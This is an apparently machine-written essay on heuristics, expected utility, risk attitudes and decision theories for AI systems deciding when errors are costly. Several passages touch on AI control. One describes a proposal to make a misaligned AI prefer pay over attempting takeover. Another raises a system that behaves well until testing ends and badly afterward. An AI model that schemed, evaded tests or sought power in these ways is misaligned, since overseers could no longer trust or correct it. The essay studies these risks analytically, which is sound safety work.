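# Heuristic decision-making by AI systems when errors are costly

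## What counts as a heuristic, an ideal standard and high stakes

Artificial intelligence systems often have to make decisions when nobody could work out the best choice in the time available, so they use heuristics. A heuristic is a decision procedure that leaves out information or computation that a full calculation would use. We can judge a heuristic by comparing its choices with an ideal standard, a rule that identifies the best choice whether or not any real system could compute it. The gap between the two matters much more when the stakes are high, as when a hospital uses a model to sort emergency patients or a software agent has permission to delete a company's files, than when a system recommends a film.

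### A shortcut that ignores the cost of error

A monitoring system watches a chemical plant and must either shut it down or let it run. If it acts (shuts the plant down) and there was no hazard, the false alarm costs c_FP, for "false positive". If it holds back and the hazard was real, the miss costs c_FN, for "false negative". A correct choice costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. Then:

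- expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP
- expected cost of holding back = p × c_FN

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN. Moving the terms with p to one side gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and so acting is better when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than holding back.

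Suppose a system follows the shortcut of acting only if the hazard is more likely than not, and the probability of the hazard, p, is 0.1. If both errors carry a loss of 1, the threshold for acting is 0.5. Holding back has an expected loss of 0.1 and acting has one of 0.9, so the shortcut picks the better act. If a miss instead carries a loss of 99, while the evidence and the loss from a false alarm stay the same, the threshold drops to 0.01. A system that follows the shortcut still holds back, at an expected loss of 9.9, when acting would have an expected loss of 0.9. Because the shortcut ignores the losses, it picks the worse act exactly when p falls between the true threshold and one half.

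The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so raising one relative to the other can change which act is best. Multiplying both by a million leaves the threshold at 0.01 and the best act unchanged, but makes each wrong choice a million times worse.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold and apply it to cases such as a student who may drop out of college. Needless academic support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. The rule also works for problems stated as gains, because subtracting each action's payoff from the best payoff available in the same state of the world gives the two error costs. In another version of the student's case, they removed the cost of needless support and added a remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes.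 This leaves no threshold, so the right response is to report a probability and decline to decide. Six small language models, answering directly and without special training, correctly identified which cost was missing, if any, in 11 to 43 per cent of such items.

The formula requires a value for p, and estimating p is usually the hard part in practice. It is harder still when one kind of error is much worse than the other, because the threshold then moves to where small errors in p matter. A system that mistakes a 2 per cent risk for a 0.5 per cent risk makes the wrong choice if the threshold is 0.01, though the same error would not affect its choice at a threshold of 0.5. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, therefore has to be good near the threshold, which good average calibration does not guarantee.

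### Heuristics and their neighbours

*Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient cognitive processes that ignore part of the information, and treats how well they work as an empirical question. Timothy Williamson's *Heuristics in philosophy* describes them as quick, easy and imperfectly reliable ways of answering questions. The definition above is closer to Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's, but it also covers processes that leave out computation, since a chess program has complete information about the position but cannot search every line of play. It leaves out Williamson's reference to reliability because only testing can settle how reliable a given shortcut is.

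Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a heuristic from a setting where errors can be fatal. A decision tree sorts incoming heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions. One question is whether the patient is over 62.5 years old, so being 63 or 90 makes no difference to the result. The sorting may end after one answer, and the tree does not weight or add up the answers.

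People often run heuristics and biases together. A heuristic is a procedure, whereas a bias is a systematic gap between a procedure's results and some standard. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's taxi-cab problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces, keeps the two apart nicely. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In that city 85 per cent of cabs are Green and 15 per cent Blue. A witness who gets colours right 80 per cent of the time identifies the cab as Blue. The typical answer to "how probable is it that the cab was Blue?" is 0.8, which is just the witness's reliability. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 0.41. So the shortcut "go by the witness" produces a bias of 0.39 here. In a city with equal numbers of Green and Blue cabs the identical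 shortcut gives 0.8, the correct answer, and no bias at all. (Some critics of the experiment deny that 0.41 is the right standard in the first place, which is a reminder that a bias exists only relative to one.)

An approximation algorithm also leaves out computation, so it falls under the definition, but a theorem limits how bad its result can be. One such algorithm addresses the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It builds the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, then follows that network around, using every road twice and skipping any city already visited. If a direct road is never longer than a detour, the resulting trip is at most twice as long as the best one, because the best trip with one leg removed also connects all the cities and so cannot be shorter than the network. Always going to the nearest unvisited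 city is simpler and often works well, but no fixed multiple of the shortest trip limits how long the result can be. Heuristics usually lack such a bound. Humphrys, in lecture notes on AI, describes a rule of thumb that gives a good answer most of the time, with no guarantee that it won't fail in some situations. A route twice as long as the shortest may be acceptable for a delivery van but useless for an ambulance, so when errors are costly, a proven bound is worth having only if it limits the quantity that matters.

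A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions that a training process has fitted to data or rewards. The term refers to how a procedure was made, while "heuristic" refers to what it leaves out, so one procedure can be both. For example, Todd and Gigerenzer adapted their three-question tree from statistical work by Leo Breiman and colleagues, who had fitted it to hospital data. But training on noughts and crosses can produce a table with a best move for every position, which is a learned policy but not a heuristic, because it leaves out nothing that bears on the choice.

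### In what sense a language model's answer is heuristic

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and spends a roughly fixed amount of computation on each. If the user wants only the answer, the model has to do any weighing of probabilities against the harm from errors within a few such steps. Anyone can see what the heart-attack tree ignores by reading it, but nobody can yet do that in general for a large neural network. Calling a model's answer heuristic is therefore mostly an inference from behaviour. Researchers give the model everything the full calculation needs and check whether its answers agree with that calculation.

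Yamin and colleagues tested six open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. Each model reported a probability and an action in the same response. The researchers compared the action with the one the decision threshold picks for that probability, so ignorance of the subject could not explain a mismatch. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities, and larger models did barely better. When the prompt asked for the calculation step by step, the rate fell to between 5 and 8 per cent for three of the models. The weaker models still erred on 15 to 50 per cent of items, whether they reasoned step by step or followed a worked example.

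When answering directly, the models seem to have skipped a calculation that some of them could do in writing. In the same experiment, the models first estimated the probability from the evidence alone, but their estimates changed when the prompt also included costs and payoffs, even though the evidence was the same. Reasoning in writing did not reliably fix this. The average shift beyond sampling noise was 0.16 to 0.24 for direct answers, and 0.10 to 0.27 when the models reasoned in writing or had the worked example. Comparing expected costs exactly does not help much if the probability used has already shifted by 0.2.

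Reasoning effort is the amount of intermediate text a language model produces before it answers, often set by the user. More effort gives the model more steps of computation and lets it write down partial results to use later. It adds no new facts about the plant or the patient unless the model also consults outside sources, and the text may contain shortcuts, such as a guessed probability followed by correct arithmetic. A long answer can therefore be as heuristic as a short one, though the shortcut may come at a different step. Yamin and colleagues compared answers where the model was asked to reason with answers where it wasn't, and kept the Qwen models' built-in thinking mode off, so their figures don't show the effect of gradually raising the effort on a large commercial model.

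### Expected utility and regret

The most common ideal standard, which the plant example used, is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an option P leads to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is V(P) = Σ pᵢ × u(xᵢ), where the utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. Minimising expected cost is the same thing with the signs reversed. If utility is money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5, and the same bet with a two-thirds chance of losing is worth €0.

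One argument for adding up outcomes in this way comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will rank options as if by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions. Ordering requires that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences do not run in a circle. The Archimedean condition requires that, given a best, a middling and a worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. An agent that would not accept even a tiny chance of disaster for any ordinary gain violates the Archimedean condition, and philosophers disagree about whether the agent or the condition is at fault.

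Regret is how much worse a procedure did than the best procedure in a stated comparison class would have done, so the figure depends on the class. In the plant with costs of 99 and 1 and a hazard probability of 0.1, the "more likely than not" shortcut has an expected regret of 9.0 per decision against the threshold rule (9.9 minus 0.9). Against an oracle that knows whether the hazard is real, and so makes no errors, the shortcut's regret is 9.9 and the threshold rule's is 0.9. That 0.9 shouldn't count against the threshold rule, because it results from not knowing whether the hazard is real.

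### A criterion for the best act and a procedure for choosing

Expected utility ranks acts but does not specify how to find the top-ranked one. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", separated these two matters in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. He called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals within the limits that circumstances impose, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

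For some problems the distinction makes little difference. If the task is to find the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements, food prices and nutrient contents determine the answer, and a standard algorithm finds it. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is much harder. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips, and a computer checking a billion a second would need almost two years to try them all. For 25 cities it would need about ten million years. Better exact methods have solved some very large instances, but every known one can still take exponentially long in the worst case. Simon argued that for such problems a theory of rationality has to be about efficient procedures for finding good solutions. He pointed to expert chess players, who seldom examine as many as a hundred branches before a move.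 They recognise patterns from earlier games, search a few promising lines and stop when they find a move that is good enough, a strategy Simon called satisficing.

Expected utility can still serve as a criterion for judging choices made without calculating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with the axioms of arithmetic, which determine which sums are right even though nobody would prescribe them to improve a child's sums. A system is not at fault just because it never calculated an expected utility. But if it holds back at an expected loss of 9.9 when acting had an expected loss of 0.9, it has chosen badly, even if its method is sensible in most cases. A criterion can also apply to whole programs instead of single acts. For example, a program is boundedly optimal if it does at least as well, on average over a stated set of environments, as any other program its machine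 could run.

### Large losses, irreversible losses and Christiano's low-stakes setting

The stakes of a choice are how much worse the outcome is if the choice is wrong than if it is right, and whether the loss can be repaired. Writers on AI use "high stakes" to mean several things that don't always occur together.

"High stakes" often means just a large loss. Afroogh (2021), in *A Contextualist Decision Theory*, compares an even chance of winning 20 or losing 10 with an even chance of winning 20 million or losing 10 million. The second bet's expected value is a million times higher, yet many people would refuse it. Afroogh concedes that this does not refute expected utility, since the fear of ruin may be one of the values included in the calculation. He claims that higher stakes call for more careful reasoning towards the same goal. Someone with a cheap lottery ticket may rely on intuition,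 while a parent choosing heart surgery for a daughter ought to consult experts. He argues only from examples like these, but they fit Simon's distinction, because the procedure has to improve while the criterion stays the same.

An error is irreversible if neither the agent nor its overseers can return to the earlier position. An irreversible error can be small, such as deleting the only copy of an unimportant memo, and a large error, such as a mistaken bank transfer of ten million, may be fully recoverable if the bank can recall the transfer the next day. The threshold formula has no separate symbol for irreversibility, so whoever sets c_FN has to include the value of every later choice that the error closes off. If they count only the immediate damage, the threshold comes out too high.

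The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines stakes for a whole setting, relative to how quickly errors can be corrected. *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and care instead about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In his formal version, T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss any single output can cause, assuming the AI behaves as its overseers want in every later step, and k is the number of steps before experience from one decision can reach the deployed model through training. The goal is a total result within a constant multiple of ρ × k × √T of what an aligned model, one that does what its overseers want throughout, would have achieved.

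This is a regret bound relative to the aligned model. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted average loss per decision shrinks, from a level proportional to ρk/100 after 10,000 decisions to one proportional to ρk/1,000 after a million. The value of ρ already accounts for reversibility, since a mistake that good later decisions can repair adds only the loss from repairing it. Because the bound also depends on k, an error rate that is tolerable in a system that engineers retrain every night may be intolerable in one they retrain once a year. The bound is worthless if a single output can destroy most of what is at stake, because that loss would still fall within it. Christiano notes that proofs of such bounds for the standard training method require convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), which neural networks do not have, and he offers only an informal argument that something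 similar should hold for them.

A setting can meet Christiano's definition of low stakes and still be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. No single decision matters much there, but things could still get steadily worse if people cannot understand what the individual pieces do.

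## Rival standards for decisions with a catastrophic outcome

Expected utility is one of several standards for judging a choice, and these standards often lead to different choices when one possible outcome is a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system can follow either of two policies. Policy A gains 10, but 1 time in 1,000 it loses 5,000 instead. Policy B always gains 4. These figures are utilities, so they already reflect that a second million is worth less to most people than the first. A heuristic that always takes the safe option will choose B, and whether that is a mistake depends on the standard.

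### Expected utility and maximin

A's expected utility is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 4.99, against 4 for B, so by this standard B was the wrong choice. One argument for accepting this conclusion rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences. Another is that A does better in the long run. Over 1,000 independent runs, A's expected total is 4,990, against 4,000 for B.

The long-run argument depends on the system carrying on after a disaster, but the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 runs of A is 63 per cent. If the first disaster ends the whole programme, A completes only about 632 runs on average and gains about 3,155. Expected utility then favours B, but a designer will see this only by evaluating the runs together rather than scoring each one separately.

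Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A's worst outcome is −5,000 and B's is 4, so maximin picks B. It needs no probabilities, which is its main attraction when nobody can estimate them, and whoever follows it knows the worst that can happen. The main objection is that it ignores probabilities even when they are known. It would still reject A if the chance of disaster were one in a billion and B gained only 0.01. The choice also depends on which outcomes the modeller lists. If B also had a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 6,000, its prospects would hardly change, but maximin would switch to A.

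### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule that uses the probabilities but can give bad outcomes extra weight. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes this gives

value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the better one. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², A is worth −5,000 + 0.999² × 5,010, or about −0.015, and B is still worth 4, so B wins easily. Squaring the probability amounts to playing the gamble twice and keeping the worse result, which nearly doubles the weight of a rare disaster (from 0.001 to 0.001999).

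Buchak argues that two people can want the same things, hold the same beliefs and still reasonably disagree about strategy. One may prefer a guarantee of something moderately good, and the other a chance of something very good. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, illustrates the preference for a guarantee with a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and most people choose the chance of $5 million.

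In both cases, moving to the riskier option swaps an 11 per cent chance of $1 million for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Expected utility theory therefore requires choosing the safer option in both cases or the riskier option in both, unless the two are equally good. Buchak's rule allows choosing the safer option in the first case and the riskier one in the second. If $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million and r(p) = p², the certain $1 million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.9901. In the second case, the 10 per cent chance of $5 million scores 0.02 and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million scores 0.0121.

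The main objection is that this violates Independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. In practice, the verdict can change with the number of decisions someone evaluates together. If a developer treats 1,000 independent runs as a single gamble, the p² rule values A at about 2,400 and B at 4,000, so B ranks higher. For 10,000 runs, the values are about 41,000 and 40,000, so A ranks higher. The developer could then approve a policy for the whole deployment that each agent would reject if it applied the same rule to its own run. Clatterbuck and colleagues make a related point about a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would decline one toss but accept a hundred, so risk aversion may make less sense for AI agents that can repeat a choice many times.

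### Robust satisficing when the probability is in doubt

So far we have assumed that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. If it is actually 2 in 1,000, A's expected utility falls to 9.98 − 10 = −0.02. B becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds 1 in 835. Distinguishing 1 in 835 from 1 in 1,000 by experiment would take roughly 100,000 trials, and few people would accept running them if each failure were a real catastrophe.

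*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing for such cases. The decision-maker asks what outcome would be good enough and picks the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a version that analysts at the research institute RAND developed for "deep uncertainty", where the evidence does not support any single set of probabilities. In one application, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of both. They used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of economic and climate assumptions, identified the five assumptions that mattered most, and looked for a policy with low regret across the resulting scenarios.

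Mogensen and Thorstad state the rule for probabilities as follows. Take every probability assignment that the evidence leaves open, check whether each option's expected utility is satisfactory under it, and choose the option that passes on the largest share. Suppose the evidence allows any chance of disaster between 0.5 and 2.5 in 1,000, and every part of that range counts equally. The shares are then:

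| Test | Policy A passes on | Policy B passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of at least 3 | 45% of the range | 100% |
| Expected utility of at least 4.5 | 30% | 0% |
| Higher expected utility than the other policy | 35% | 65% |

The case for the rule is that a policy can be the best on an analyst's best guess but catastrophic on other guesses that fit the evidence equally well. Some cautious rules also consider a range of probabilities. One such rule ranks options by their lowest expected utility in the range. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this gives the most pessimistic probabilities too much weight, since it ignores how the options do under the others.

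They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" rather than choose the policy that is best on the largest share of the range, as in the table's last row. They answer with an argument from voting theory. Suppose B, the safe policy, comes in two nearly identical versions, each the best on half of the range where B used to lead. Each version is now best on about 33 per cent of the range and A is still best on 35, so A is chosen because the two versions split B's share. Counting satisfactory results avoids this, because both versions of B can be satisfactory on the same part of the range.

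The most serious objection is that the rule implicitly uses probabilities. Judging that an option passes on "more" of the range requires a way to measure the range. Giving equal weight to every chance from 0.5 to 2.5 in 1,000 looks just like believing that the chance is 1.5 in 1,000 on average, which gives A an expected utility of about 2.5. The decision-maker could then have just compared 2.5 with 4. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that the weights need not be probabilities if no assignment is uniquely correct, because there is then nothing for the weights to be probabilities of. They are not sure how persuasive this is, and they note that advocates of the method often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct assignment exists. The reply also fails when the rule counts possible futures instead of probability assignments, since exactly one future will happen.

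The threshold is a problem too. The rule picks B at a threshold of 3 and A at 4.5, and the RAND analysts seem to leave the choice of threshold to the decision-maker. That gives a lot of freedom to a company that wants to justify a risky system.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Under expected utility, a large enough loss can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Suppose somebody suggests that B has a one-in-a-trillion chance of setting off events that lose 10 trillion. The expected loss is 10, so B's expected utility drops from 4 to −6, and A becomes the better choice even if A's own risk is 2 in 1,000. If the chance is one in a quadrillion instead, the expected loss is only 0.01 and B is still the better choice. The decision therefore depends on which of the two probabilities is right, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish them.

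Critics object that expected utility can let a remote catastrophic loss dominate a decision, but the cautious alternatives give that loss even more weight. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² nearly doubles its weight, and maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, however unlikely. Robust satisficing avoids the problem only if the analyst excludes the scenario as implausible, which is itself a judgement about probability.

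One repair is to ignore outcomes below some minimum probability. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that some agents treat both the best and the worst remote outcomes this way. But the answer then depends on how finely someone describes the risk. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000, A's disaster counts when it is described as a single event with a chance of 1 in 1,000. If it is described as a thousand different accidents, each with a chance of one in a million, none of them counts. A system that ignores a one-in-a-million risk in each of a million independent decisions also has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

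Another fix is to cap how much any outcome can count. If no loss counts for more than a million, a one-in-a-trillion chance can subtract at most 0.000001 from an option's value. But near the cap, a disaster ten times as large counts as hardly any worse, which is hard to accept when the losses are lives. The cap does have the advantage that the result doesn't depend on how someone describes the accidents.

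### Whose attitude to risk an AI should have

An AI that acts for other people needs some attitude to risk, and it isn't obvious whose attitude it should adopt. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two models. A proxy agent, such as an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in its user's name, should copy the user's attitude. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good results, so its developers may set its attitude to risk or limit the range of attitudes allowed.

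The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes three positions on what attitude to risk an agent should take when deciding for someone else. On the deferential view, the agent should adopt that person's attitude. On the required view, an outside standard, such as strict expected utility, fixes the right attitude. On the permissive view, any reasonable attitude is acceptable, including the agent's own.

The choice of standard depends heavily on whether people value caution for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's savings on a wild bet and wins. If the client valued caution only as a way to protect her money, she has lost nothing, but if she minds having such risks taken with her savings, the bet was bad for her even though it paid off. This question will come up often because most people are not neutral about risk. In Charles Holt and Susan Laury's lottery experiments,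 which Clatterbuck and colleagues review, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse and only 6 to 15 per cent were risk-seeking.

Developers often won't know a user's attitude to risk. For such cases, Buchak proposes assuming the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them in that car, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this proposal counts the harm of exposing people to losses but leaves out the harm of denying them gains. A client whose planner is more cautious than she is loses a chance of a better retirement, and treating that as the lesser harm already assumes risk aversion. The objection is convincing for ordinary investments, where a dollar lost and a dollar not gained are much the same. It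 is less convincing if A's loss is irreversible, because the user can recover from missing a gain of 6 but may never recover from losing 5,000.

An agent's attitude to risk can also change without anyone choosing it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when their resources run out. The threat of a forced stop creates trade-offs that change how the agent behaves, and the person it works for may not share those trade-offs.

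Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) defends caution for a different reason, the safety of everyone else. It proposes training AIs to value each additional amount of money or computing power less than the last. An AI with the wrong goals would then prefer a fairly reliable salary to a gamble on seizing power. The suggested utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. With α = 0.01, a 50 per cent chance of unlimited wealth has an expected utility of 0.5. An offer of $394 has a slightly higher expected utility if the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay as promised, so the AI cooperates.

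Forethought notes that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, because it changes how the AI values money, not how it weighs probabilities. But too much risk aversion backfires. With α = 1, the same AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. A risk-averse AI would also still attempt a takeover if it were almost certain of success. How far training on small gambles carries over to enormous ones is uncertain, although in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* it raised a small model's rate of safe choices at astronomical stakes from about 2 per cent to between 46 and 67 per cent.

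### Evidential Blackmail

To calculate an expected utility, an agent needs to know what would follow from each act, and decision theorists disagree about how to work that out. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that the agent had performed it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) want designers to define the best decision before building heuristics for it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, they use a blackmail case to distinguish the two theories.

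An AI that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can read the AI's code and predict its behaviour perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends a message demanding $100 million, but only if one of two things is true:

- there is no scandal, and she predicts that the AI will pay
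- there is a scandal, and she predicts that the AI will refuse

The message explains all this without revealing which of the two is true.

An evidential agent that receives the message reasons that there is no scandal if it pays and there is one if it refuses. It expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. A causal agent reasons that paying can't change whether the scandal has happened. If it now gives the scandal probability q, its expected loss in millions of dollars is 150q + 100 if it pays and 150q if it refuses, so it refuses whatever the value of q.

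The causal agent does far better here. The scandal is equally likely whether an AI would pay or refuse, but an AI that would pay receives the demand whenever there is no scandal. Its expected loss before any message arrives is therefore 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or $100.2 million. An AI that would refuse has an expected loss of only 0.004 × 150, or $0.6 million.

Soares and Fallenstein then change the case so that the causal agent does badly. A blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the AI at least $150 million unless it pays her $100 million within a day. She releases it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so the causal agent pays. The blackmailer can predict this, so she releases the virus. She would not have attacked an AI that refuses to pay.

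*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory meant to handle both cases. A functional agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best result, given that an accurate predictor has computed the same function. In the scandal case, a different output would change whether the message arrives but not whether there is a scandal, so the agent compares losses of $100.2 million and $0.6 million and refuses. It also refuses in the virus case, because an AI whose function outputs "refuse" does not get attacked.

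Defenders of causal decision theory reply that such problems prove little because they reward irrational dispositions. Anyone can invent a predictor who pays people for always choosing the alphabetically first option, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their predictors respond only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides. They call problems of this kind fair, but admit they have no satisfactory formal definition of fairness. They also have no general method for working out which facts depend on a function's output, which they describe as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

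The disagreement is sharpest when the predictor can make mistakes. In another of their cases, the agent can pay $1,000 to stop a blackmailer's program that will otherwise cost it $1 million, and the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 9 times in 10,000. A policy of refusing costs $900 on average and one of paying costs $1,000, so the functional agent refuses. It refuses even if the program is already running and refusing is certain to cost it $1 million. A causal decision theorist can agree that it would have been worth committing to refuse beforehand, and still think that an agent that made no such commitment should pay.

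None of this affects the choice between A and B as long as nobody is predicting the system, because the three theories agree whenever an act is connected with the rest of the world only through what it causes. Even imperfect predictions break that condition. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who can foresee with 90 per cent accuracy whether their system will cooperate with them.

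## Whether the ideal must be defined before a heuristic can be trusted

Evidential, causal and functional decision theory disagree about what an AI should do when somebody can predict its behaviour. Designers could ignore the dispute and build a heuristic that seems to work. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that this would be a mistake for a system more capable than people. Their argument has four steps:

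1. Tests cannot cover all the situations that a very capable system will meet.
2. High confidence in such a system therefore requires an account of why its procedure decides well.
3. Nobody can give that account without a formal statement of what the best decision is.
4. Designers should then build practical heuristics that approximate the procedure in that statement.

The formal statement would be a rule that takes a description of an environment, an agent within it and a set of preferences, and returns the best policy available to the agent. Soares and Fallenstein want this rule so that designers know what a heuristic is supposed to achieve. They don't offer it as an algorithm, and no machine could run it.

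### What tests can show

To show how a test could mislead, they cite a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the best ones, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant, so the simulation would not have revealed it.

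*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses an artificial problem to show how weak the evidence from testing can be. An engineer wants a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. She can't read the code, so she runs the program and watches. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that hers won't, she has to watch for as long as the longest such delay among all programs of the same length. As program length increases, that delay grows faster than any computable function.

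Few engineers would demand certainty about an arbitrary program, but Demski and Garrabrant also raise a more practical worry. Machine learning usually aims at good average performance, but a few moments in a system's use can matter far more than the rest. A system that could tell when testing had ended might behave well until then and badly afterward, and its average score would not reveal the problem.

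This applies more to systems that face more varied situations. The controller in the chemical plant reads a fixed set of sensors and chooses between two actions, so engineers can test most of its operating range. A software agent with access to the internet and a company's files is much closer to the kind of system Soares and Fallenstein had in mind.

People might have grounds to trust even a very general system without an account of why its procedure decides well. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested that a system could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations, or cases where people might not approve of its reasoning, and check with them before acting. This would limit the damage from a poor decision procedure. But the ability to recognise unfamiliar situations has to work in those situations, so the difficulty with testing still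 applies to that ability.

### Defining the problem or comparing results

In their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein defend the need for a formal statement by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. He reasoned that a calculating machine works because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves, working backwards from the end of the game. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers could now see what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. For example, a program that scores a position by counting pieces is estimating the result of a full search. Soares and Fallenstein think it would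 have been hard to justify confidence in any chess heuristic before Shannon described ideal play.

But programmers can also find out which of two chess programs is better by having them play each other, which requires only the rules of the game. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes this point about heuristics in general in a discussion of his post *Decision theories as heuristics*. He says we can compare heuristics by how well they perform, and that this takes a model of the world and a way of valuing results, but not the ideal.

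The post claims that much of the debate about decision theories is already about heuristics. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a clear box that holds $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the clear one. On the usual account, a causal agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change their contents, and an evidential agent takes only the opaque box because people who do so nearly always end up rich.

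Cotton-Barratt replies that these answers come from applying each theory quickly to the most obvious features of the case. A careful causal agent might not be sure how the predictor works. If it thought there was more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that its choice somehow determined what is in the box, the possible million would outweigh the $1,000 and it would take one box. A careful evidential agent would also consider all the evidence that causes never run backwards in time, and might take both.

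If the theories are heuristics, it matters how much computation and how detailed a description of the situation each one needs. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people could then discuss the hypothesis that causal decision theory may be best when any other agents are simple enough to model well, and updateless decision theory when they are not. Updateless decision theory picks a whole policy before taking any observation into account.

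One commenter answered that "we don't know what we're approximating yet", or how well the existing theories approximate it. Another warned that treating the theories as heuristics could cause misunderstandings, such as the idea that updateless decision theory is only a device for dealing with other agents. The theory also matters in a puzzle about a lone driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the ideal might be more worth studying, but still thought people could tell without it that some heuristics are better than others.

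For most decisions he seems to be right. In the plant, comparing expected losses shows that the threshold rule beats the "more likely than not" shortcut, and the rival decision theories give the same answer. Comparing results is harder when somebody is predicting the system. In the case of the blackmailer with a virus, an AI that pays does better if results are counted from after she has released it, while one that refuses does better if they are counted from before. Whoever sets up the comparison has to choose a starting point, and that choice favors one theory over another.

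### Leaving the problem to the system

Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a very capable system might not repair the flaws in its own decision procedure, because it would judge each repair by the procedure it already has.

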